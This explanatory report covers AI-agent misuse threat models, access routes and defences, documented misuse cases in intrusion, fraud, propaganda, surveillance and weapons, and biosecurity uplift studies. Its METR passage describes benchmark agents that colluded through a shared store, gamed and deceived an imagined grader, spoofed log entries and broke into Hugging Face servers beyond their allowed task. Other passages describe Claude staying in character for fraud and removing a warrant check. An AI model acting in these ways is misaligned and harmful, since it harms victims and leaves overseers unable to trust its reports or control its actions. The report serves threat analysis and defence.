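# How malicious actors could obtain and use AI agents, and which defences address each route

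## The parts of a misuse threat model

A misuse threat model sets out who might deliberately use an artificial intelligence (AI) system to cause harm, what steps they would take, and what could stop them. The method comes from cybersecurity and national security, where planners set out an adversary's options before choosing defences. AI developers and government agencies now apply it to AI models. It matters most for AI agents, which can carry out long tasks that a criminal group would otherwise have to do by hand or pay someone to do.

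### Basic terms

An AI agent is an AI model with a goal and tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. A chatbot waits for the next question after each reply, but an agent built on the same model can run a command, read the result, choose the next command and continue for hours or days with little human input.

An AI agent runs on a model, whose weights are a very large file of numbers set by training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model or alter it by training it further (fine-tuning). Most users never handle the weights. They use a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, through an app or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). The provider can see each request, decline it, and close the customer's account. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer can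 neither see what people do with their copies nor switch them off.

Safeguards are the measures a provider uses to refuse, detect or stop harmful use of a model. Training can teach the model to decline certain requests. Classifiers, which are separate programs, can scan requests and replies for signs of misuse, and staff can investigate the accounts the classifiers flag. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so every copy keeps it until somebody trains it away, but a copy run outside the provider's systems lacks the provider's classifiers and investigators. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

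Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with an AI system than without it. Marginal risk is the risk that one model adds beyond what other available models and tools already allow. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group working without AI breaks into 2 of every 100 hospitals it tries. With a freely downloadable model it breaks into 8, and with a newly released hosted model it breaks into 9. The new model's uplift is 7 break-ins per hundred attempts, but its marginal risk is only 1, because a group that lost access to it would go back to the free model. A regulator who looked only at uplift might ban the new model expecting to prevent 7 break-ins per hundred attempts, but the ban would prevent only 1.

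### One outcome, four routes

The outcome in a threat model is the harm at the end of the chain, such as stolen data or an epidemic. The access route is how the attacker gets to use a capable AI system. A mitigation is any measure that makes a route harder, a harmful act less likely to succeed, or its damage smaller. Public arguments often fail to separate these. For example, "AI will help criminals attack hospitals, so companies must train their models to refuse" includes an outcome and a mitigation but leaves out the route, and whether the advice is good depends on the route.

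In the examples that follow, a criminal group wants to extort a hospital. It plans to get into the hospital's network, copy patient records, lock the systems that staff depend on and demand payment. Only the way the group gets its agent changes from one example to the next.

A malicious actor might open an ordinary account with an AI company and present its requests as authorised security testing. The company can check who the customer is and use classifiers to flag the requests. Its investigators can also spot a pattern across a week of innocent-looking questions and close the account.

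The group might instead buy a stolen API key, the secret string a provider uses to recognise a paying customer. The key belongs to an honest software firm that has already passed the identity checks, so those checks don't stop the group. Closing the account hurts the firm, while the group only has to buy another key. Classifiers still scan the traffic, unless the provider has relaxed them for the firm's own security work. The effective mitigation is to control the key itself, with a short lifetime, a spending limit, and an alarm when a customer that normally processes invoices starts probing hospital networks.

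If the group downloads an open-weight model, the provider has no account to close and no logs to read, and the group can train away the model's refusals. The developer's last chance to intervene was before release, when it could have filtered dangerous material out of the training data or kept the model hosted for a while to see how people used it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in its guidelines for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), that wide release of the weights severely limits any later attempt to roll the model back.

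Finally, the group might obtain the stolen weights of a model that its developer never released, though a ransom gang would probably have to buy them from a more capable thief. The group would then be in much the same position as if it had downloaded a publicly released model, except that the stolen model may be stronger. The useful mitigation is to prevent the theft by securing the developer's offices and networks. NIST suggests giving few employees access to the weights, requiring two people to act together, and guarding against the removal of very large amounts of data. It also advises developers not to build a model that depends on secrecy for its safety until they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft.

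Offline backups and up-to-date software would help the hospital in all four cases, because they act on the intrusion, wherever the agent came from.

NIST uses "unauthorized use" to mean misusing access that the provider legitimately granted, for instance by jailbreaking a model or breaking its terms of service. It uses "unauthorized access" to mean gaining access that the provider never granted. The hosted account is a case of unauthorised use, while the stolen key and the stolen weights involve unauthorised access. The downloaded model fits neither term well, because the developer gave everyone access and, although a licence may forbid extortion, nobody can take the copy back.

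### How official and industry guidance builds a threat model

The NIST guidelines are voluntary and still in draft. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, released the second draft, AI 800-1, in January 2025. The accompanying notice, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, invited comments until 15 March 2025. In early December 2026, NIST's news list still showed the second draft and no final version. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The latest name follows an executive order by President Trump that renames AI "super intelligence", or SI, as Dinner (2026) reported in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. The centre still works on misuse. NIST's *Towards Best Practices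 for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a consultation on how to measure uplift, which runs until 22 February 2027.

AI 800-1 remains useful because it breaks the work into steps. Before training a model, a developer forecasts what the model will be able to do, mainly from evidence about similar models already in use. It then writes a "threat profile" for each way in which somebody might misuse those abilities. A profile has four elements:

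- the threat actor or actors
- the chain of tasks they must complete to cause the harm
- how relevant the model's abilities are to each task
- the harm that the model could help them bring about

In the hospital example, the attackers would find a badly protected network, enter it, spread through it, steal the records, demand a ransom and launder the money. An agent might do much of the early work but very little of the laundering, which is why the tasks are listed separately. NIST points out that often only some tasks in a chain benefit from a model, and that existing controls, such as those on dangerous physical materials, may affect the real risk far more. One ability can also call for several profiles, since a criminal organisation and a state, for example, would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways.

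The developer next estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, compared with what the attacker could do with existing tools. It then tests the model, adds safeguards, and has a "red team" of friendly attackers try to get past them. NIST acknowledges that this part of the science was weak at the time of the draft. It says safeguards are often brittle, since a model that declines a harmful request will often comply when somebody rewords it. It also says testers may lack the time, money or rare expertise of a real adversary, and suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk measured in tests and the risk expected in the real world.

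The threat profile has no separate entry for the access route. The document mentions it elsewhere, in an objective about protecting the model from theft and in an appendix on chemical and biological weapons, where the ability to steal weights or get round safeguards counts as one attribute of the actor. A developer could therefore fill in all four elements for the hospital example without recording whether the gang has an account or a copy of the weights, even though much of the defence depends on this, as the example above shows.

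Industry practice is broadly similar. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, decide which dangers deserve special rules. The Forum defines threat modelling as a systematic process for anticipating how threat actors might use advanced AI to cause harm and mapping the pathways to that harm. Analysts can work backwards from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crash, to find the points where AI would help. They can also start with a model's ability and consider what someone might do with it. The Forum recommends doing both, with help from forecasts, expert surveys and tabletop exercises in which participants act out an attack.

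The Forum's members reserve these frontier frameworks for a narrow set of risks. A risk is more likely to qualify if the model adds to it in a way existing tools do not, if there is a credible path to extreme harm, if that harm could be rapid or irreversible, and if it is very large. The Forum defines "large" as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. Extorting one hospital falls well short of that, so a company would have to handle it under its ordinary usage rules. The published frameworks therefore leave out much of the crime that agents make easier.

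NIST and the Frontier Model Forum both use marginal risk, but the Forum warns of a problem it calls "risk creep". If each developer compares its new model with whatever its rivals have already released, each release can appear to add little risk while the total keeps rising. Measuring against a fixed date in the past avoids this problem, but it may hold back a careful developer while less careful ones go ahead. The Forum leaves the choice between the two baselines open.

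### Plausible, effective, observed

A threat profile is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it can be strong or weak. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers a way to sort that evidence by plausibility, performance and observed use, for any system and any malicious use.

Plausibility is whether X can do Y even once. In the hospital case, a red team might test whether an agent can get through a practice network built to resemble a hospital's. Success shows that the use is plausible, but failure is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because a better prompt, an extra tool or a second try may bring out an ability the testers missed. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They suggest that testers treat a use as plausible if the model comes close enough that later improvements could make it succeed.

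Performance is how well the system does the task, which affects whether someone with other options would choose it. An agent that gets into only one practice network in fifty, at great expense, is a poor substitute for a competent human hacker. The relevant measurements are quality, reliability, cost, and improvement over other methods, including skilled people working without the system. Uplift and marginal risk belong at this stage.

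Observed use means that real people do Y with X. The evidence comes from providers' monitoring, journalists and other investigators, and incident databases. Goldstein and Sastry warn of selection effects in this evidence, since criminals hide what they do. The access route also biases the evidence, because a provider can count the extortionists it catches on its hosted model, but nobody keeps logs for a model running on a gang's own machines. A record with many cases on hosted models and few on downloaded ones may therefore reflect only a difference in monitoring.

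People often treat evidence about one of these stages of AI misuse as evidence about another. For example, they cite a laboratory demonstration as evidence of what criminals are doing, or take the absence of known cases as proof that a system lacks a capability.

### Misuse and misalignment

Everything so far assumes a person who intends harm. Misalignment is a different danger, in which an AI system pursues aims that nobody gave it. NIST's draft covers only deliberate misuse, and the Frontier Model Forum lists dangerous autonomous behaviour as a separate domain from weapons and cyberattacks.

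Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that it made sense while AI was a tool that people operated step by step. A person misusing an agent, however, tells it to carry out a task by itself. After that first instruction, a misused agent may behave identically to a misaligned one.

Ngo also found that technical work on misuse and misalignment overlaps. Monitoring users' requests and monitoring models' behaviour require much the same tools. A model that hides its real aims until a certain moment is hard to detect for the same reason as a model with a backdoor, a secret trigger that someone has planted to change its behaviour. An AI sending another AI a message that makes it misbehave resembles a human jailbreaking a model. On governance, he argued that the identity of the actor matters more than the label. Terrorists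 with an open model and a state with a weapons programme both count as "misuse", yet they may call for opposite policies on open models. Ngo would replace both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, whoever leads it. This definition fits a coup better than a ransom gang, which wants money.

The argument for keeping the categories is that they call for different defences. Identity checks, account closures and prosecution work only when a person intends harm. Confining an agent to a sealed environment or limiting the passwords it can reach protects against the agent itself, but a gang that runs its own copy will leave those limits out. A model that faithfully does what its user wants is aligned by one common standard, but it would also be useful to an extortionist.

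An attack in July 2026 tests both positions because no malicious person directed it. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken that way. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they shared a store of software packages. One agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders there and that other agents could read the folders' names. Over the following days, about 1,200 agents used the store to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

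Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They treated the answers as unusable because the benchmark's paper had led them to expect a grader that would read their transcripts and reject the shortcut. OpenAI was running no such check. Much of their later activity was meant to deceive this imaginary grader, and their search for clues about it led them to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet. Early the next day it discovered how to upload a dataset that made the company's server return unrelated files, and by that afternoon another agent could run commands on the servers. About 700 agents took part before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified flaw, and their recorded reasoning shows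 that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

These figures are estimates. METR sent three people to OpenAI for six days, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR expects that some of the agents' errors remain.

Much of the episode supports Ngo. Hugging Face would have seen the same exposed passwords, malicious upload and spread from server to server if a gang had been responsible, and cutting off access worked without anyone first establishing the motive. Safeguards against malicious users might also have helped. OpenAI had switched off the cyber classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol for the test, and METR thinks classifiers would probably have blocked many of the attack's steps, though it did not investigate this. Even who gave the orders is less clear, because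 one agent handed out hundreds of assignments that other agents may have taken for legitimate instructions. Incident responders have reason to treat misuse, malfunction and unintended actions together, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers harms from all three under one heading.

On the other side of the argument, this case has no access route to describe. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so no identity check, key control or protection against theft of the weights would have made any difference. Separating the agents properly and removing impossible tasks from the benchmark would have helped, but neither would slow down a gang with a stolen key. The agents could also alter the record of what they had done. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, METR found "spoofed" entries, where the record showed one command while the agent had run another. All the cases it found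 were small trials, but a provider that relies on its logs to catch a hostile customer can usually assume that the customer has not rewritten them.

Ngo's argument is therefore strongest once an agent is already acting against a target, because the same monitoring and repairs then work against both dangers. It is weakest at the earliest stage, when a malicious person must obtain a capable system. Each way of obtaining one gives defenders an opportunity to intervene that never arises with a developer's own misbehaving agents.

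## Harms already seen: intrusion, fraud, propaganda and surveillance

Much of the public evidence about what malicious users do with AI agents comes from the companies that run the models. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All involved Anthropic's Claude models.

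Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. Roughly, speed is how quickly an operation moves, scale is how many victims or how much material one operator can handle, and depth is how far the operator can get into unfamiliar systems or specialist work. Analysts can't observe the same operation run without AI, so they have to estimate uplift from what similar attackers managed before, or from how many people the work would otherwise have needed.

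### Intrusion

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for an espionage group that public reporting links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. Anthropic's count includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign "hit" all of them.

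According to Anthropic, the group stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and copied the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a North African government agency.

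GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting the stolen data. Its most unusual use of AI was to keep its malware hidden. Security products recognise a malicious program partly by its signature, a distinctive feature that defenders have seen before. Once defenders share a signature, the attackers normally have to stop and build a replacement. The group had agents watch for detection, and when a security product flagged one of its programs, the agents repeatedly altered and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. The human operators mainly stepped in to refine the written instructions for the automated work.

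The state espionage group would almost certainly have spied on Ukrainian ministries without Claude, and it would still have had its own malware. Claude mainly helped it work faster, so new detection signatures delayed it for less time. Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", but it publishes no before-and-after timings and says only that attackers can "at least in theory" outpace new detections. The group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used them to send malware to guests. Microsoft had described this method in July 2026, which supports Anthropic's account of how the attack worked but doesn't show how much of it the agents did.

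ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. Anthropic found several groups of users it suspects are affiliates. One suspected affiliate broke into an online software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens from the private areas of more than 40 companies on Microsoft's shared cloud service. A service issues a sign-in token after somebody logs in, and a thief who holds a valid one can often act as that person without a password. Anthropic reports that AI agents did nearly all of the work.

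Other suspected affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One intrusion went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Some of the attackers ran their agents on AI keys stolen from earlier victims. Anthropic calls this approach "vibe hacking": the operator sets a general goal, such as retrieving data with a stolen password, and leaves the rest to the agent, often without understanding the system it is stealing from.

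These thefts were large partly for reasons unrelated to AI. A supplier that stores data for hundreds of companies exposes all of them when a thief gets in, and ShinyHunters already had a record of very large thefts. The agents added speed and depth, since someone working by hand would have had to learn how each system was arranged before finding anything worth taking. Without agents, a team of experienced thieves could probably have managed the token theft, but it seems unlikely that one person could have done it in 34 hours.

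Google has described an even faster operation, from the second quarter of 2026. An attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to steal passwords and other credentials on a large scale. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* quotes Google's researchers as saying that the attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours. The agents followed instructions in text files, and they scanned for weaknesses, fixed their own errors and changed internet addresses without waiting for the operator. CyberInsider reported that they compromised thousands of credentials belonging to third parties. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's own addresses.

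The six hours probably don't include the original break-in, because SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* places it before the attacker assembled the agents. SecurityWeek attributes the attack to TeamPCP, a group known for attacks on open-source software, while SiliconANGLE and CyberInsider say only that the attacker wanted money.

Google found no new hacking technique in the campaign. A competent criminal could have written scripts to do the same thing without AI, but writing them and repairing them when they failed would have taken longer. The time saved also gives defenders less chance to notice an attack before it is over. ITPro quotes a prediction from Google that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

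As of September 2026, Google had not seen attackers use AI to find an unknown flaw and exploit it against real targets with no human involvement. In November it reported something close to that, after its analysts found an exposed server running a multi-agent system they called exploit_agent. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system compares the code of widely used software before and after a security update to work out which flaw the update repaired. It then writes an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) and runs it. Comments in the code were in Russian, and the victim data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

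The system was more limited than Otto's headline suggests. People still had to set it up and supply its AI keys, and the flaws it exploited already had fixes, so a website that updated promptly would have been much safer. It helped attackers by shortening the time between the release of a fix and the first attack. Neither Otto nor Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, gives the number of victims.

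Google also counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. The count does not measure AI's contribution, since it includes flaws that people found and exploited without AI. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a case with a clearer link to AI. Criminals had planned a mass attack using a zero-day in a popular administration tool. The flaw allowed them to bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. Google inferred that an AI model had helped because the code read like a textbook and included an invented severity score. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

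Many AI-written exploits do not work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language common on websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them failed and were probably AI-generated. The agent systems that do work are currently easy to notice. Markovic quotes Google's judgement that they "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic and code.

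Malicious operations that give AI more autonomy do not necessarily do more damage. Anthropic found that autonomy makes operations faster, larger and cheaper, but that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

### Fraud

A China-based app studio, GTG-15001, built more than 20 dating apps and advertised the people on them as real. About three-quarters of the profiles were characters played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages. The apps targeted users in the United States, who bought in-app coins once they had used up their allowance of messages and matches.

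The studio told the characters never to admit that they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. It also hired real people to reassure suspicious users by making video calls and following them on social media. Anthropic gives no figure for the money that users lost. The harm went beyond money, because people disclosed serious illness or acute distress in some of the conversations that Anthropic sampled. Claude sometimes identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character in its replies.

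If a person sent one message a minute for eight hours a day, they would send 6,720 in two weeks, so matching Claude's output would take about 350 people working without a day off. The studio already employed people to chat, so it could have run the same fraud on a smaller scale without AI. Claude mainly increased the scale, and made it cheap enough to keep up long conversations with people who might spend very little.

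Refusal training was poorly suited to stopping this fraud because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play with an AI companion and included neither the payments nor the false advertising. Only someone who looked at many accounts together, and at the apps they served, could detect the fraud.

### Propaganda

Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news websites, GTG-54002, to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some of them from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different readers. The articles appeared under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories and spread them. The network's politics changed from country to country,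 so Anthropic concluded that the network worked for whoever paid.

Hardly anyone seems to have responded. Anthropic placed the network in Category Two of the six-level Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations by how far their material spreads. At that level, the material had appeared across the network's own sites and accounts, with no sign that real communities had picked it up. Anthropic attributes this limited reach partly to having acted early. But the sites were publishing coordinated stories by 11 September 2025, and Anthropic disrupted the operation no earlier than December, so the network had more than two months to find readers.

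Without AI, the agency would have needed writers and translators and would have produced far fewer articles. The extra output did little for the network's customers, however, because the hard part was finding an audience. Another of Anthropic's cases supports this. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare pro-Russian material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station. Anthropic rated that operation Category Four, two levels above the agency's, because the material aired daily on an existing station and other local outlets carried it.

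In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly concluded that AI had given no "breakthrough capabilities" to the groups linked to Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia that were using it to research, write and translate political material.

### Surveillance

In Mali, one person appears to have used Claude to do the work of a software engineering team. Anthropic believes the person was an independent consultant working with the state intelligence service. The work produced Lakana 360, a system for monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, and flags people who use encryption.

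Malian law requires a court order before the authorities can obtain some of these records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes an intelligence file on any phone number. Anthropic cites findings by the US State Department and Human Rights Watch that Mali's security services have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists, but it does not link the system to particular arrests.

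Claude designed and wrote the software. The finished system runs on computers in Mali with locally hosted AI models, so although Anthropic could close the consultant's account and halt their development work on Claude, it could not switch off the system.

Mali's government might have obtained something similar without AI by hiring more engineers or buying from a surveillance company. Either would have taken more money or involved more people, some of whom might have objected or talked. AI mainly added depth of expertise, letting one consultant do specialist work across telephone networks, voice recognition and government databases.

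AI can also help choose whom to watch. In Iran, a unit with ties to the security services used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but it complied with many requests to build surveillance tools. A request for a browser extension or a database interface can look like ordinary programming, even when its purpose is to identify dissidents.

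### Conventional weapons

The weapons work that Anthropic found is not known to have hurt anyone. The most advanced case is GTG-87001, a group in northern Yemen that was developing a guided rocket and two missile designs, including a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The group used Claude in place of software engineers, mainly on the programs that steer and stabilise a rocket. It assigned separate copies of Claude to write code, do research and review the code.

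The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests but not all, partly because the group hid its purpose and divided the work among many sessions. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude.

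The group already had hardware, some expertise and an open-source autopilot to start from. Claude probably shortened the programming and let the group manage with fewer engineers. It is unclear how much closer this brought the group to a working weapon, since Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded one. A Russia-based team that used Claude to program a swarm of attack drones had made less progress. Anthropic found simulations and tests on real circuit boards, but no evidence that the drones had flown.

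### Whether these cases are typical

Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Cases chosen this way can establish that an agent has done something, but not how often this happens.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), also from Anthropic, examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches what each user did to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Of these users, 69% had used AI to develop tools for an attack, usually malware. Only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. The typical user was preparing an attack, whereas the agents in the ShinyHunters cases were working inside the victims' systems.

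Guru and colleagues gave each user a risk score based on the user's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the likely impact. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample is not random and may leave out crude or brief attempts.

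Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed. Google Threat Intelligence Group found in May 2026 that attackers most often used AI for research and troubleshooting, as other people do. But by November, the use of agents in live attacks had spread well beyond a few high-profile cases. Markovic reports an FBI alert about ARTEX, an open-source agent system built for authorised security testing. Since at least August, attackers had used it against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors.

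Sources disagree most about whether AI reduces the skill attackers need. Anthropic claims that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), a study of data from the criminal underground, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion and calls the reality "prosaic". It found criminals using AI in large, low-profit schemes such as click fraud, and in the routine administration of crime. It did not find that AI had widely lowered the skill needed for criminal programming, where beginners could already rely on ready-made tools. "Vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and AI writes it, was common among criminals in 2026 but worked well only for people who were already skilled.

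The two sides disagree partly because they looked at different evidence. The underground study covers a broad criminal population and dates from March 2026, before many of the attacks described here. Anthropic reports on those of its customers who stood out and on people using stolen access. It can see what they did with Claude, but has much less evidence of what they could have done on their own. For example, one French-speaking activist used agents to help break into at least 14 of 42 political, media and related targets. Anthropic treats this as a case of AI turning a low-level activist into a serious threat, but the same record would fit a capable programmer who used agents to get more done. The evidence that AI lets one person do the work of several is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it lets an unskilled person do the work of an expert.

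## Harms that could be catastrophic: biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure

Whether AI lets an unskilled person do an expert's work matters most for biological weapons. Very few people have the skills to start an epidemic deliberately, which protects everyone else. If AI made those skills common, a deliberate epidemic would become more likely even if no more people wanted to start one. Infrastructure raises a similar question, because a criminal who can break into a power company's computers usually can't turn off the power.

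### The stages of a biological attack

A biological attack begins with intent. The attacker then needs enough knowledge to choose a pathogen (an organism that causes disease) or a toxin and to plan the work, and must obtain materials and equipment. Next, the attacker makes a first working sample in a laboratory, produces a usable quantity, and releases it to expose people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviewed the evidence on these steps and found that AI helps mainly with the digital tasks.

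Acquiring knowledge is the stage where the most work can be done on a computer. An AI model can summarise papers, compare options, draft a plan and suggest why an experiment failed. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). AI is less useful for obtaining materials. An agent can search catalogues and fill in order forms, but somebody has to make, ship and receive the goods, and companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

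Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skills people learn by doing a task or watching others do it, such as keeping a sample sterile or noticing that cells look unhealthy. Automation may make the need for these skills less of a barrier to attackers. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which an OpenAI model wrote scripts that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA correctly. They also describe a system of AI agents and a two-armed robot that grew cells about as well as people do. An attacker would still need the robot and somebody to supply and maintain it. Producing and releasing a biological weapon are also physical tasks. A model could give advice about them, but nobody can safely run a realistic test, so there is little public evidence of how much the advice would help.

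The number of stages in an attack affects how much AI help adds to the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has a 50% chance of getting through each of the five stages after intent, and so about a 3% chance of completing them all. If AI guaranteed success at the knowledge stage, the total would rise to about 6%. If it instead raised the chance at every stage from 50% to 70%, the total would rise to about 17%. Real stages aren't independent, since a clumsy group will probably fail at several of them, but a model that writes excellent plans may still add less risk than one that is fairly useful at every stage.

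### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of how much AI helps people with laboratory work. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups: 77 could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. The tasks represented the main steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants worked with a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

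The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. AI users did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further, with a larger share of the AI group completing each of 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show technique that text can only describe.

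The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people in the internet group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not help novices enormously, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

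Experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) had also overestimated the participants, expecting success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range once they knew the trial's results and had seen one another's forecasts. However, the trial's evidence was about models that were soon out of date.

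In November 2026, a reanalysis by researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND gave a different picture of the result. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. Participants began the DNA task by choosing which of 17 pieces to use and how to join them, which they could do entirely on a screen. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used pieces and a method that could have worked. Of these, 12 succeeded, so their success rate at the bench was 41%, about twice the 21% (12 of 56) that the original count implies.

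So bad advice on a computing problem probably explains some of the failures that had seemed to come from a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at lab work, and the participants would still have had to grow the cells and produce the virus.

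Participants in the trial also did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain supplies, as an attacker would, and they did the steps as separate exercises. So even a much better result with newer models would not show that a novice could complete the whole chain alone.

### Newer models and more skilled users

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full laboratory trial with late-2026 models. Studies of work done entirely on computers find much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

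The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial of a newer model, Beam. Novices had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, some using an early version of Beam and others using Kimi K3, a rival model. Comparing two models measures marginal risk directly, because everyone in the trial had AI. But the participants did no laboratory work and the result was not statistically significant, so the trial can't establish whether Beam adds to the risk. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

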